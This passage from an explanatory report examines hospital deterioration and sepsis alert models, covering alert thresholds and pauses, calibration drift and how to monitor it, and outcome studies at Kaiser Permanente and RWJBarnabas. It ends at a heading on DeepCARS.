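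A threshold of 94 best separated the alerts that led doctors to act from those that led only to observation. It would have removed about 229 of the observation-only alerts, but also about 178 that doctors acted on. Few of the observed patients died (the paper gives both 1.8% and 9.7%), so doctors were probably right to only observe most of them. But setting the threshold from doctors' responses is risky, because if doctors overlook a certain kind of patient, the new threshold may stop alerts for those patients.

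### Pausing repeat alerts

A patient who stays above the threshold can trigger the same alert repeatedly. Duke's newer deterioration model updates its scores every 20 minutes, so without a pause, a patient at high risk all day would trigger 72 pages. According to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, the system stops all pages about a patient for six hours after each one, which limits them to about four a day. The pause was originally four hours, and nurses helped the team lengthen it.

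The model went live in May 2025 on the university hospital's step-down units, which care for patients too ill for an ordinary ward. By mid-April 2026 it had sent 3,966 pages about 1,437 hospital stays, or almost three per stay even with the pause. The average since launch is about 12 pages a day, but the institute gives the current rate as 8.7. The rate has therefore probably fallen, perhaps because of the longer pause and because the team excluded patients on comfort care.

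The pause is dangerous if a patient's condition changes soon after a review. If a nurse gets a page at noon and finds the patient stable, but the patient starts to bleed at 2 pm, the system would send no new page until 6 pm, however high the score rose. Bedside staff might notice the bleeding, but hospitals use the alert partly because staff sometimes miss such changes. A hospital could reduce this risk by having the system page again during the pause if the score rises much further.

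A hospital could also pause alerts about a patient but keep the patient on the screen. The first version of Sepsis Watch had a 12-hour pause that removed patients from view. Sendak and colleagues report that the team dropped it in the second version so that nurses could always see every patient.

Hospitals can test pauses in alerts on old records before introducing them. Capan, Hoover and colleagues (2018) used eight months of records from three hospital units to test three sets of rules for triggering and muting early warning alerts. For each set, they estimated the number of alerts and the chances of recognising deterioration early. Such a test should also count the patients who deteriorated during a pause, since a lower alert total doesn't show how many there were.

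Hospitals can also stop alerts about patients whom staff already know to be deteriorating. MDedge's *Preventing sepsis alert fatigue* describes an alert at the University of Pennsylvania that was noisy partly because it did not separate these patients from those whose deterioration staff had not noticed. But staff may know a patient is ill and still be late with treatment. If a hospital takes an order for antibiotics as proof that staff are aware, it should also check that the patient has received them.

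### Tiers and rising scores

Tiers let a hospital keep a low threshold without treating every alert as an emergency. In the worked example, nurses could give the 41 alerts above the higher threshold a full 15-minute review and the other 73 a three-minute look at the chart. That would take about 14 hours instead of 28.5. The four extra patients would all be in the lower tier, so the shorter review is safe only if nurses do the quick checks and can recognise those patients from the chart.

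Duke Regional Hospital plans to sort alerts into critical, high and medium tiers. Before the launch, the team logged 119 alerts from five departments between January and March 2026. The team is comparing these alerts with emergency calls, intensive care transfers and deaths, and will set the thresholds based on the results and the nurses' capacity. Using local data is better than copying the thresholds from Duke's main hospital, but with 119 alerts, the positive predictive value of each tier will be very uncertain.

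A system can also send an alert when a patient's score rises quickly, even if it is still below the threshold. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* notes that unusual changes in vital signs may come hours before a deterioration. Suppose the threshold is 40. A patient whose score goes from 10 to 30 in two hours may need a visit more urgently than one with chronic lung disease who has been at 45 all week. Sending alerts only for rapid rises would spare staff repeated alerts about the second patient.

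Alerting only when a patient's risk score rises sharply would miss patients who are already very ill when they arrive and stay that way, and those who get worse gradually. A single wrong reading could also trigger a false alert. A rise therefore works better as an addition to a fixed threshold, although that means more alerts unless the hospital raises the threshold. There is little evidence on how many alerts this approach would prevent.

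### Reading the notes before sending an alert

Software can also do part of the review before it sends an alert. COMPOSER, an earlier sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, could withhold a prediction when a patient's data differed too much from its training data. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) reports 78% fewer false alerts than with an ordinary neural network in another hospital's emergency department. But the PPV was only slightly higher, at 13.4% compared with 13.0%. If the false-alert and PPV figures count alerts in the same way, the number of correct alerts must have fallen by almost the same percentage as the number of false ones.

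The newer version, COMPOSER-LLM, adds a language model that reads doctors' and nurses' notes, but only in uncertain cases (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). If COMPOSER's score is 0.75 or higher, the system sends an alert without consulting the notes. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, the language model searches the notes for signs and symptoms of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculator uses these findings to rank the possible diagnoses. The system then sends an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspicion of bacterial infection.

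| | COMPOSER alone | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| **Past records** | | |
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| PPV | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| False alerts per day, 20 patients | 18 | 4 |
| **Live data, May–June 2024** | | |
| Sensitivity | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| PPV | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alerts per day, 20 patients | 16 | 4 |

The filter removed three-quarters of the false alerts and missed almost no additional patients, partly because the new version considers patients with lower scores. The original COMPOSER sent alerts only at 0.6 and above. The new version also considers scores between 0.5 and 0.6, so the cases it gains there can make up for those it loses at higher scores. The language model could not have done this alone, since it caught only 34% of sepsis cases when it had to identify them from the notes without COMPOSER's score.

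The PPV would be lower in most emergency departments because sepsis is less common there. About 17% of the patients in the past records had sepsis, compared with 6.4% of emergency visits at Duke. If the system flagged the same shares of patients with and without sepsis at Duke, its PPV would be about 28% instead of 53%. That would still be about three times the 9% PPV that COMPOSER itself would have there.

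Two clinicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the false alerts and agreed that 31 of those patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these alerts would still have been useful. But for scores in the middle range, the system sends an alert only if it finds a suspected infection in the notes, so the reviewers were bound to find many. If a doctor had already written down the suspicion, staff may also have learned nothing new from the alert.

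The patients most at risk from this filter are those whose infection nobody has suspected yet. Their notes may not mention it, or may be hours out of date, and a score of 0.7 would then produce no alert. An average sensitivity of about 71% doesn't show whether the system misses these patients more often than others. A hospital could find out by recording every alert the filter blocks, then checking how many of those patients later developed sepsis and whether anyone had suspected an infection when the filter blocked the alert.

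## Does a deployed model stay calibrated, and how can a hospital tell?

An alert threshold that suits a response team at launch may not suit it two years later. Patients, treatments and record-keeping change, but the model still calculates risk from the patterns in older records. The resulting loss of agreement between predicted and observed risk is called calibration drift. A hospital that monitors only the AUROC can miss it.

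### Why predictions go out of date

A hospital's mix of patients changes when it opens a cancer centre or cancels planned surgery, and the model's training data may have included few patients like those now on its wards.

A model can also lose calibration as care changes. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, overestimated risk more and more over the years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the death rate EuroSCORE predicted rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

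New tests and software can cause drift even if patients and treatments stay the same. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that predicted deaths within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The researchers detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure. The network's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with nervous system diseases. But not every change in the laboratory matters. The researchers found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage.

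A model can also look inaccurate when its alerts work, because staff who act on an alert may prevent the event it predicted. A hospital has to identify which of these causes is responsible before it changes anything. A missing blood test calls for a software repair, but a model that looks worse only because its alerts are working may need no change.

### What drift does to a fixed threshold

Suppose that patients with a predicted risk of 10% now have the event only 6% of the time. The odds of the event have fallen from 1 in 9 to about 1 in 16, which is a change of −0.55 in log-odds, or log(p / (1 − p)). If the same change applies to every patient, the other scores are wrong too:

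| Risk on the screen | Actual risk now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 13% |
| 40% | 28% |
| 60% | 46% |
| 80% | 70% |

Replacing the left column with the right one would not change the AUROC, because the patients stay in the same order. But a hospital that set its threshold at 60% now sends alerts about patients whose real risk is as low as 46%. More of its alerts will be false, and it would have to raise the threshold to 72% to limit alerts to patients whose real risk is at least 60%.

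Drift in the other direction is more dangerous. If real risks had risen by 0.55 in log-odds, the model would show a 46% risk for a patient whose real risk was 60%, and would not trigger an alert.

Statisticians describe both kinds of error with one equation:

log-odds of actual risk = a + b × log-odds of predicted risk

In the example, a is −0.55 and b, the calibration slope, is 1. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Such a model might predict a risk of nearly 100% for patients whose actual risk is 75%, and nearly 0% for patients whose actual risk is 25%. Its average prediction could still be exactly right, so a hospital needs to compare predicted and observed risk at several risk levels as well as overall.

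### Nine years of kidney-injury predictions

The best-known study of calibration drift is *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained seven regression and machine-learning models on 2003 data to predict sudden kidney damage in American veterans' hospitals, then tested them on patients admitted up to 2012.

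The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but all the models increasingly overestimated risk. Over the same period, the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The log-odds therefore fell by 0.23, less than half the shift in the worked example. If every patient's log-odds had fallen by that amount, a displayed risk of 60% would have meant an actual risk of about 54%.

The regression models drifted more than the random forest and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) found broadly the same pattern in models that predict death within 30 days, except that a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights drifted about as little as the random forest. So a hospital that wants a model it can inspect doesn't necessarily have to accept faster drift.

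Other studies have found the opposite. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a 2025 review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression kept a calibration slope of about 1 in later years, while models based on decision trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Because these findings conflict, the type of model is a poor guide to how often a hospital needs to check the model's calibration.

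### Do recurrent networks drift faster?

Recurrent networks might be more vulnerable because they also learn the timing and order of readings, which depend on hospital routines. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies to Mitigate Model Drift of a Machine Learning Prediction Model*, trained six kidney-injury models on 2019 records from a hospital in Sichuan, China, and tested them on records from the next two years. The table shows the AUROC of three of them. The attention network, which the team designed, is a recurrent network with extra components for short-term changes.

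| Test data | Recurrent network | Attention network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, cross-validation | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.822 |
| January–June 2020 | 0.758 | 0.856 | 0.791 |
| July–December 2020 | 0.764 | 0.822 | 0.780 |
| January–June 2021 | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| July–December 2021 | 0.761 | 0.776 | 0.828 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models that rely on trends over time drift most, but the ordinary recurrent network doesn't fit this explanation well. Nearly all of the drop in its AUROC came in the first six months, and the score then hardly changed for a year and a half. The starting figure, from 2019, was probably too high. The team had resampled the data to include more cases of kidney injury, and if copies of the same case were in both the training and test portions, the network would have scored well by recognising them.

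The attention network's steady fall from 0.856 to 0.776 looks more like real drift. Logistic regression went from the least accurate of the six models in 2019 to the most accurate by the end of 2021. Retraining on all the data collected so far reduced the decline, especially in the models that used trends.

Kidney injury stayed between 5.6% and 5.8% of admissions, so the hospital could not have spotted this problem by tracking that rate. But the share of kidney-injury patients who had arrived through the emergency department rose from 27% to 52%. The study doesn't show what happened to calibration, because the measure it used for calibration was really sensitivity.

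Recurrent networks also seem to lose more accuracy than a simpler method when they move to a new hospital. *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* compared methods for forecasting patients' measurements at hospitals left out of the training data. The error of an LSTM, the type of recurrent network Duke used, rose by 12.8%, compared with 7.9% for the simplest method. But the LSTM's error was still about a third of the simplest method's, so a model that loses more accuracy can still be the better choice.

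Some models stay accurate much longer. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, a Hong Kong study, found that a decision-tree model trained only on 2008 data had an AUROC of 0.85 for patients admitted in 2018, compared with 0.88 for a model trained on 2017 data. By contrast, *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that a model trained on a single year of Duke records lost 11.5% of its performance in two years, while a method designed to resist drift lost 2.6%. A more cautious method declined even more slowly, but its worst accuracy was lower than that of the others, apparently because it gave too little weight to useful signals.

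Drift doesn't always make a model less useful. Researchers who followed models of kidney injury, sepsis and delirium for several years found that calibration had shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models' net benefit had not changed. A small shift has little effect if few patients have scores near the threshold.

### COVID-19 and the Epic Sepsis Model

Drift can also be sudden. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original Epic Sepsis Model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The count used a threshold of 6 and included at most one alert per patient per day.

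| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The increase occurred partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, which left mostly sicker patients on the wards. If the 953 patients with alerts had all stayed and only others had left, the share with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14%. It reached 21% because the number of alerts also rose by 43%.

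The study did not examine whether the alerts were correct, so the increase does not prove that the model had become less accurate. More than a quarter of patients admitted in the first wave died or needed intensive care, and many of the alerts may have identified people who were in danger. These alerts could still have been unhelpful, because most hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

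The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, when nurses reported that they were getting too many. In the first week after the first case, the total number of alerts fell slightly while the share of patients with an alert was already rising, so a hospital that watched only the total would have missed the increase.

### When a correct alert looks false

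Suppose a model sends alerts about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate with ordinary care. Staff respond to every alert and prevent 20 of the 40 deteriorations. The hospital's records will show 20 correct alerts and 80 false ones. The PPV seems to have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though the model was right about the patients' risk.

Lenert and colleagues (2019) point out that a model will appear to degrade faster when the model and the treatment that follows it are more effective. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that staff may then lose trust in a model that is helping their patients.

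Retraining can make this worse. In the example, a new model would learn that patients like these have a 20% risk. If the hospital's threshold is 30%, these patients will no longer trigger alerts. Staff will stop giving them early treatment, and the number who deteriorate will return to 40 in every 100. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes this as "updating away useful signals".

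The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a 2023 study in which Vaid and colleagues simulated the problem using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. With sensitivity held at 90%, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after being retrained once on data that its own use had affected. A model of deaths built after a kidney-injury model was already in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. A hospital that runs separate alerts for sepsis, kidney injury and general deterioration could therefore distort the data used to train all three. The size of these losses depends on how effective the simulated treatments were and how often doctors followed the predictions, and hospitals rarely know either figure.

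*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients even while its accuracy holds steady, and that a fall in its ability to rank patients may be a sign of benefit. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives certain transplant patients a 9% chance of survival. Doctors refuse them a machine that adds oxygen to the blood because the chance is below 10%, the patients die, and the retrained model puts the chance for such patients at 0%.

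Ward alerts can also cause the outcome used to judge them. If a cautious doctor, because of an alert, transfers to intensive care a patient who would have recovered on the ward, a hospital that counts such transfers as deteriorations will record the alert as correct.

### Telling drift from success

The most reliable way to measure drift is to withhold some alerts at random. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the score can't influence. Their outcomes show what happens without the alert, so the hospital can use them to check or retrain the model. A hospital could do this permanently with a small group of patients by calculating their scores but hiding them from staff. Comparing their outcomes with those of other patients would also show whether the alert helps.

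Patients whose alerts are withheld lose any benefit from them. If the hospital in the example generated 1,000 alerts a year and withheld 100 of them, about 40 of those patients would deteriorate, compared with 20 if their alerts had been sent. The hospital would still have only a rough estimate of the true risk in this group, probably between 31% and 50%.

A larger hold-out set harms more patients but improves the model for everyone else. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the size, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, as an example. It proves that, with a well-chosen hold-out set, the total harm grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients, so eight times as many patients means only about four times as much harm. Several hospitals that share a model could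 therefore use a hold-out set with less harm per patient than one hospital alone.

Withholding alerts is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether they help, as with most sepsis models. It becomes harder once staff believe in the alert, which is why the team that tested Epic's alert on 600 patients stopped withholding it. A hospital could limit the harm by withholding only alerts just above the threshold, but it would then learn little about the patients at highest risk.

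Other methods rely on ordinary records and need stronger assumptions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses TREWS, a sepsis alert meant to predict who will develop septic shock under standard care alone. One approach is to look only at patients who got no extra treatment and give more weight to those who resemble the treated ones. This works badly if doctors treat nearly everyone at high risk, because few untreated high-risk patients are left. The paper instead proposes checking whether untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics still have the same outcomes as before. This is valid only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. If a doctor treats the patients who look grey and sweaty, and nobody records how they looked, the untreated patients will seem healthier than their scores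 suggest.

Developers can also design the model to predict what would happen to a patient with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues think this could prevent much of the problem, but it ideally requires data from randomised trials.

A simpler check is to compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who get no alert. Suppose the threshold is 60%. If patients scored 50–59% still have the event about 55% of the time, but those scored 60–69% have it only 35% of the time, the alert is probably preventing events. If both groups have fewer events than predicted, drift is more likely. The hospital should also record what staff did after each alert, since an alert can prevent an event only if someone acts on it.

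### What to track each day and each month

A hospital gets patients' blood results the same day but may not know for weeks who had sepsis. It therefore needs to check the data and alerts daily and the outcomes monthly.

| When | What to track | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Average and range of each input | New units, a new test or different patients |
| Daily | Share of patients missing each input | A broken data feed or a change in what doctors order |
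| Daily | Alerts per 100 patients, by ward | Sicker patients, a fault or drift |
| Monthly | Observed events divided by expected events, at several levels of risk | Calibration drift or successful treatment |
| Monthly | PPV, sensitivity and AUROC | A threshold that no longer suits the ward, or worse ranking |
| Monthly | The same figures by age, sex, ethnic group, diagnosis and route of admission | Drift that the average hides |

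Some variation is due to chance, so staff can use a control chart to decide when to investigate. It plots each day's or month's figure between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the normal value. For a hospital with 400 patients, 9% of whom normally have an alert, the limits would be about 5% and 13%. A chart of the average figures from the COVID-19 study would have given a warning two weeks after the first case, at least a week before Michigan paused its alerts.

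Monthly charts are slower to detect gradual drift. Suppose a hospital scores 400 patients a month with an average predicted risk of 10%, so it expects 40 events and the chart's limits are 22 and 58. If the real risk drops to 6%, the hospital will see about 24 events a month, still within the limits. The chart has only about a 30% chance of giving a warning in any one month. Over three months, the hospital would expect 120 events, with limits of 89 and 151, but would see about 72, which is below the lower limit. It should plot a running three-month total as well.

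Standard control charts set their limits as if the normal value were known exactly. A new alert has no long history, so the hospital has to estimate that value from the alert's silent period, and the limits should be wider if that period was short.

Hospitals can also look for drift without waiting for outcomes. Subasri and colleagues compared the pattern of their network's predictions in each two-week period with the pattern in older data. They found a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, that did not appear when they treated the pandemic as one long period. Such a test shows only that something has changed, so the hospital still has to check whether the predictions are worse.

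### When to recalibrate, retrain or switch off

Each warning should go to someone who can act on it. Technical staff should hear about a missing input within hours, and the head of the rapid response team should hear about a jump in alerts the same day. Monthly results can go to a committee like Duke's. Bedside nurses also need a way to report problems, since their complaints led Michigan to act. At least one person on every shift should have the authority to switch the alert off.

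| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An important input disappears or its values jump | Pause the alert and repair the feed |
| More alerts than the team can answer | Raise the threshold or pause the alert, then look for the cause |
| Too few or too many events at every level of risk, but good ranking | Check whether treatment explains it, and recalibrate if not |
| Worse ranking, overall or for one group of patients | Retrain, then run the new version silently before staff see it |
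| PPV or sensitivity below an agreed minimum, with no explanation | Switch the alert off |

Recalibration changes the percentages but keeps the patients in order. In the worked example, it would subtract 0.55 from every log-odds. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a 2026 review, mentions two common methods. Platt scaling estimates both a and b in the calibration equation, and isotonic regression fits a rising curve of any shape. Staff need to know when the model is recalibrated, because a patient who scored 60% yesterday may score 46% today without being any better. If the threshold stays at 60%, the number of alerts will fall.

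Retraining can fix poor ranking but carries more risk. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that a model rebuilt only on new data may overfit, learning chance patterns in a small sample. Subasri and colleagues found that long retraining could make their network lose useful patterns from older data. They got their best results by updating every 120 days with the previous 60 days of records.

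Davis and colleagues recommend updating a model when its performance changes quickly, instead of only once or twice a year. Subasri and colleagues found that updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. They report that triggered updates raised the AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not updating the model. A gain that large is hard to believe because the AUROC without updates would have to have been 0.56 or lower, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

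The hospital should write down its limits before launch, with the figures that Duke's Model Facts sheet lacked. For example, it might switch the alert off if fewer than one in ten alerts is correct over three months, unless data from withheld alerts show that treatment explains the low proportion. The hospital also needs a replacement ready, such as NEWS, and staff who still know how to use it.

It is unclear how many hospitals monitor their alerts this closely. Balcarcel and colleagues describe evidence and guidance on updating models as scarce. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* recommends that health systems combine several approaches, from preventing drift to reacting once somebody notices it. Duke could do much of this because the people who built Sepsis Watch also maintained it. A hospital that buys an alert may not have access to its inputs, and should ask for that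 access in the contract.

### A model that gives no score for unfamiliar patients

Monthly monitoring can't protect a patient whose data are unlike anything the model has handled before. COMPOSER, the sepsis model from San Diego, uses a method called conformal prediction to check each patient's data for this before it produces a score.

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* explains how this works. A neural network first condenses the patient's data into a shorter list of numbers. The software compares this list with two stored sets of examples from the training data, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. It measures how much the new patient differs from the examples in each set, and how much each example differs from the rest. It then calculates:

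p = number of stored examples at least as unusual as the new patient / number of stored examples

The software labels a patient "indeterminate" and gives no score if p, the share of examples in a set that are at least as unusual as the patient, is 5% or less for both the septic and non-septic sets. Suppose each set has 200 examples. If 6 septic and 4 non-septic examples are at least as unusual as the new patient, p is 3% for the septic set and 2% for the non-septic set, so the software gives no score. If 30 non-septic examples were at least as unusual instead of 4, p would be 15% for that set, and the model would calculate a score.

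COMPOSER withholds a score fairly often. In intensive care, this happened in 25–28% of hourly checks on non-septic patients and 12–14% of those on septic patients. In emergency departments, the figures were 14–16% and 7–10%. A patient with no score one hour may get one the next, and typically only about 1% of septic patients had no score throughout the period when an alert would have counted as correct.

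The model gives less weight to older readings, but its designers tried to prevent it from learning how often staff take measurements. This may also reduce drift, because if doctors start ordering lactate tests more freely, the model's scores should change less than those of a model that treats the order itself as a warning sign.

A rise in the share of patients without a score can be an early warning of drift, and the developers suggest using weekly or monthly figures to trigger a review. Shashikumar and colleagues note that the newer version of COMPOSER, which includes a language model, still leaves unfamiliar cases unscored. But tracking unscored patients would miss the kind of drift in the worked example, where patients look the same as before and only their risk has changed. The evidence that COMPOSER is stable over time is also limited. Its AUROC barely changed on later patients from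 the same hospital system, but those records ended in February 2020, just before the pandemic. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) followed its use in two emergency departments, where deaths from sepsis fell, but for only five months after launch.

Hospitals also have to decide what staff should see when the model gives no score. Staff could mistake a blank space for low risk, when the score may be missing because nobody has taken the patient's blood. The developers suggest separating missing data from other reasons for not giving a score, so that the screen can recommend a test. Until the model can produce a score, the nurse could use NEWS.

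## Results when a reviewing nurse or rapid response team receives the alert

Some hospitals send alerts first to a nurse at another site, who reviews the patient's chart before calling anyone. Others page the rapid response team directly. The largest study of each arrangement found fewer deaths, but both studies used logistic regression models rather than deep learning. The evidence for deep-learning alerts is weaker and comes mostly from South Korea.

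### Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses

Kaiser Permanente, which owns 21 hospitals in northern California, calls its early warning system the Advance Alert Monitor. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a logistic regression that scores ward patients every hour, using vital signs, blood tests, existing illnesses and length of stay. It sends an alert when a patient's estimated risk of an unplanned move to intensive care or death on the ward within 12 hours reaches 8%. At this threshold, the model has a sensitivity of 49% and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

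Kaiser began with two pilot hospitals in 2013, where doctors and nurses could see the scores on their own screens. *What do we do after the pilot is done* explains that, for the other 19 hospitals, Kaiser took the scores off the ward screens and put a remote nurse between the software and the response team. These changes were meant to protect ward staff from alert fatigue.

The remote nurse reads the patient's chart and calls the hospital's rapid response nurse, who assesses the patient and contacts the patient's doctor. The doctor may start a rescue plan, request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. The rescue plan can include an early move to intensive care. The remote nurse then checks that staff follow the programme's procedures. Because the alert gives up to 12 hours' warning, nobody has to respond immediately. The rapid response nurses are available 24 hours a day and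 have no regular patients.

Both the remote nurse and the doctor can decide that an alert needs no further action. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare quality agency, says the remote nurse contacts the response team "as needed".

Kaiser launched the system at one hospital after another between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar's team looked at stays in which a patient reached the alert threshold and compared those at hospitals already using the system with those at hospitals not yet using it.

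| | Not yet live (28,462 stays) | Live (15,487 stays) | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 20.4% | 15.8% | 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Admitted to intensive care | 20.9% | 17.7% | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.98) |
| Alive, at home and not readmitted at 30 days | 62.5% | 66.3% | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) |

Unadjusted mortality after an alert fell at all 19 hospitals. The researchers estimate that the programme prevented 3.0 deaths per 1,000 ward patients. At that rate, it would prevent about 460 deaths across Kaiser's 153,000 annual ward stays, although they report 520.

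It is hard to tell what prevented these deaths. The researchers found no clinically important change in how staff measured vital signs, which treatments they gave or how often they changed patients' care directives. They also couldn't establish exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when.

Among patients who never reached the alert threshold, the adjusted risk of going to intensive care also fell, by 6%, so something other than the response to alerts was probably changing too. But their risk of death barely changed (relative risk 0.97, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02). General improvements in care that helped every patient equally would therefore explain only a small part of the 16% reduction in risk of death among patients with alerts.

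The researchers counted patients whose 30-day outcome was missing or incomplete as alive, which slightly favours the programme. Every hospital was live in February 2019, the last month of the study, so most patients with incomplete follow-up were probably in the live group. At the average rate, about 1,000 patients would have reached the threshold that month, too few to explain most of the difference in deaths.

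### Direct paging at RWJBarnabas

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, sends alerts straight to the response team. It uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which did worse than NEWS in the Yale comparison. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* calls the index a proprietary machine-learning tool. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, which is not deep learning but a weighted-sum method for outcomes that fall into ordered grades.

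Before the launch, a committee at the group's main hospital checked how often the alerts fired and for which patients. It then set three score bands: green up to 30, yellow from 31 to 59, and red from 60. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a red score sends a text to the response team's phones with the main reason for the alert. The committee chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse or attending doctor to avoid delays and extra administrative work. Under the group's guidelines, the index supports doctors' judgement and doesn't replace it.

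*RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software recalculates the score every 15 minutes from 31 variables. It sends no text if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or has had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the past six hours. The texts go out immediately, but the published accounts give no deadline for reaching the patient.

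RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports a study by Thomas Nahass and colleagues in *NEJM AI*, which Xi also summarises. Among 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% before the launch to 18.6% after it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of death were 18% lower (odds ratio 0.82).

An 18% fall in the odds of death means a smaller percentage fall in the risk. Before the launch, the odds were 23.1 to 76.9, or 0.30. Multiplying by 0.82 gives 0.25, a risk of about 19.8%. The adjusted fall in risk is therefore roughly 3.3 percentage points, compared with 4.5 before adjustment. Some of the original difference probably arose because patients were less ill after the launch.

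The response team was called in 37.5% of high-risk stays after the launch, up from 25.3%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. For every 100 high-risk stays, there were about 12 more with a call and about 3 fewer deaths. For the extra calls alone to explain the drop in deaths, roughly one in four would have had to save a life, which seems too many. The team may have seen some patients sooner than it otherwise would have, or other changes may have helped.

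Even with direct paging, more than six in ten high-risk stays involved no call to the team. The rules that block texts would explain some of these. In others, a team member may have read the text, checked the chart and decided the patient didn't need a visit. If so, direct paging also includes an informal review.

### Why a staggered launch can't single out the score

Death rates can change for reasons other than the alert, which is a common problem in before-and-after studies, but Kaiser's staggered launch reduces it. In early July 2018, ten of the 19 hospitals were live and nine were not, so the researchers could compare them over the same period. Only the first three hospitals, which had the most expected deteriorations, launched in random order. Managers scheduled the other 16 around geography and the availability of launch teams.

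Staggering the rollout doesn't separate the effect of the alert from the effects of changes introduced with it. Each Kaiser hospital got the score, the remote nurse, staff training and new procedures for rescue and palliative care as one programme. If the training alone had cut mortality after an alert by 3 percentage points, the results would look the same as if the score alone had done so. To distinguish between these explanations, the study would have needed some hospitals with the training but not the score.

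Escobar accepts that a broad change in hospital culture could explain the improvement. The New Jersey researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the records and automatic texts. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself. RWJBarnabas was also finishing its move to Epic's records system in 2024, the year it launched the index across the group.

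A launch can also change which patients count as high-risk. If staff start recording vital signs more often, they will catch more brief abnormalities, and patients with milder illness will reach a score of 60. Suppose 1,000 patients reached 60 before a launch and 231 of them died. If more frequent readings add 100 milder cases, 5 of whom die, mortality falls from 23.1% to 21.5% even though no lives were saved. Adjusting for severity removes some of this error, which is less of a concern at Kaiser because vital-sign measurement changed little there.

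Randomising patients would avoid most of these problems. *A randomized trial of real-time automated clinical deterioration alerts* tested alerts sent to a rapid response team this way. According to Escobar, patients in the alert group had shorter stays, but their rates of intensive care admission and death did not change. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study and could have missed a moderate effect on deaths.

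### DeepCARS in Incheon and Busan

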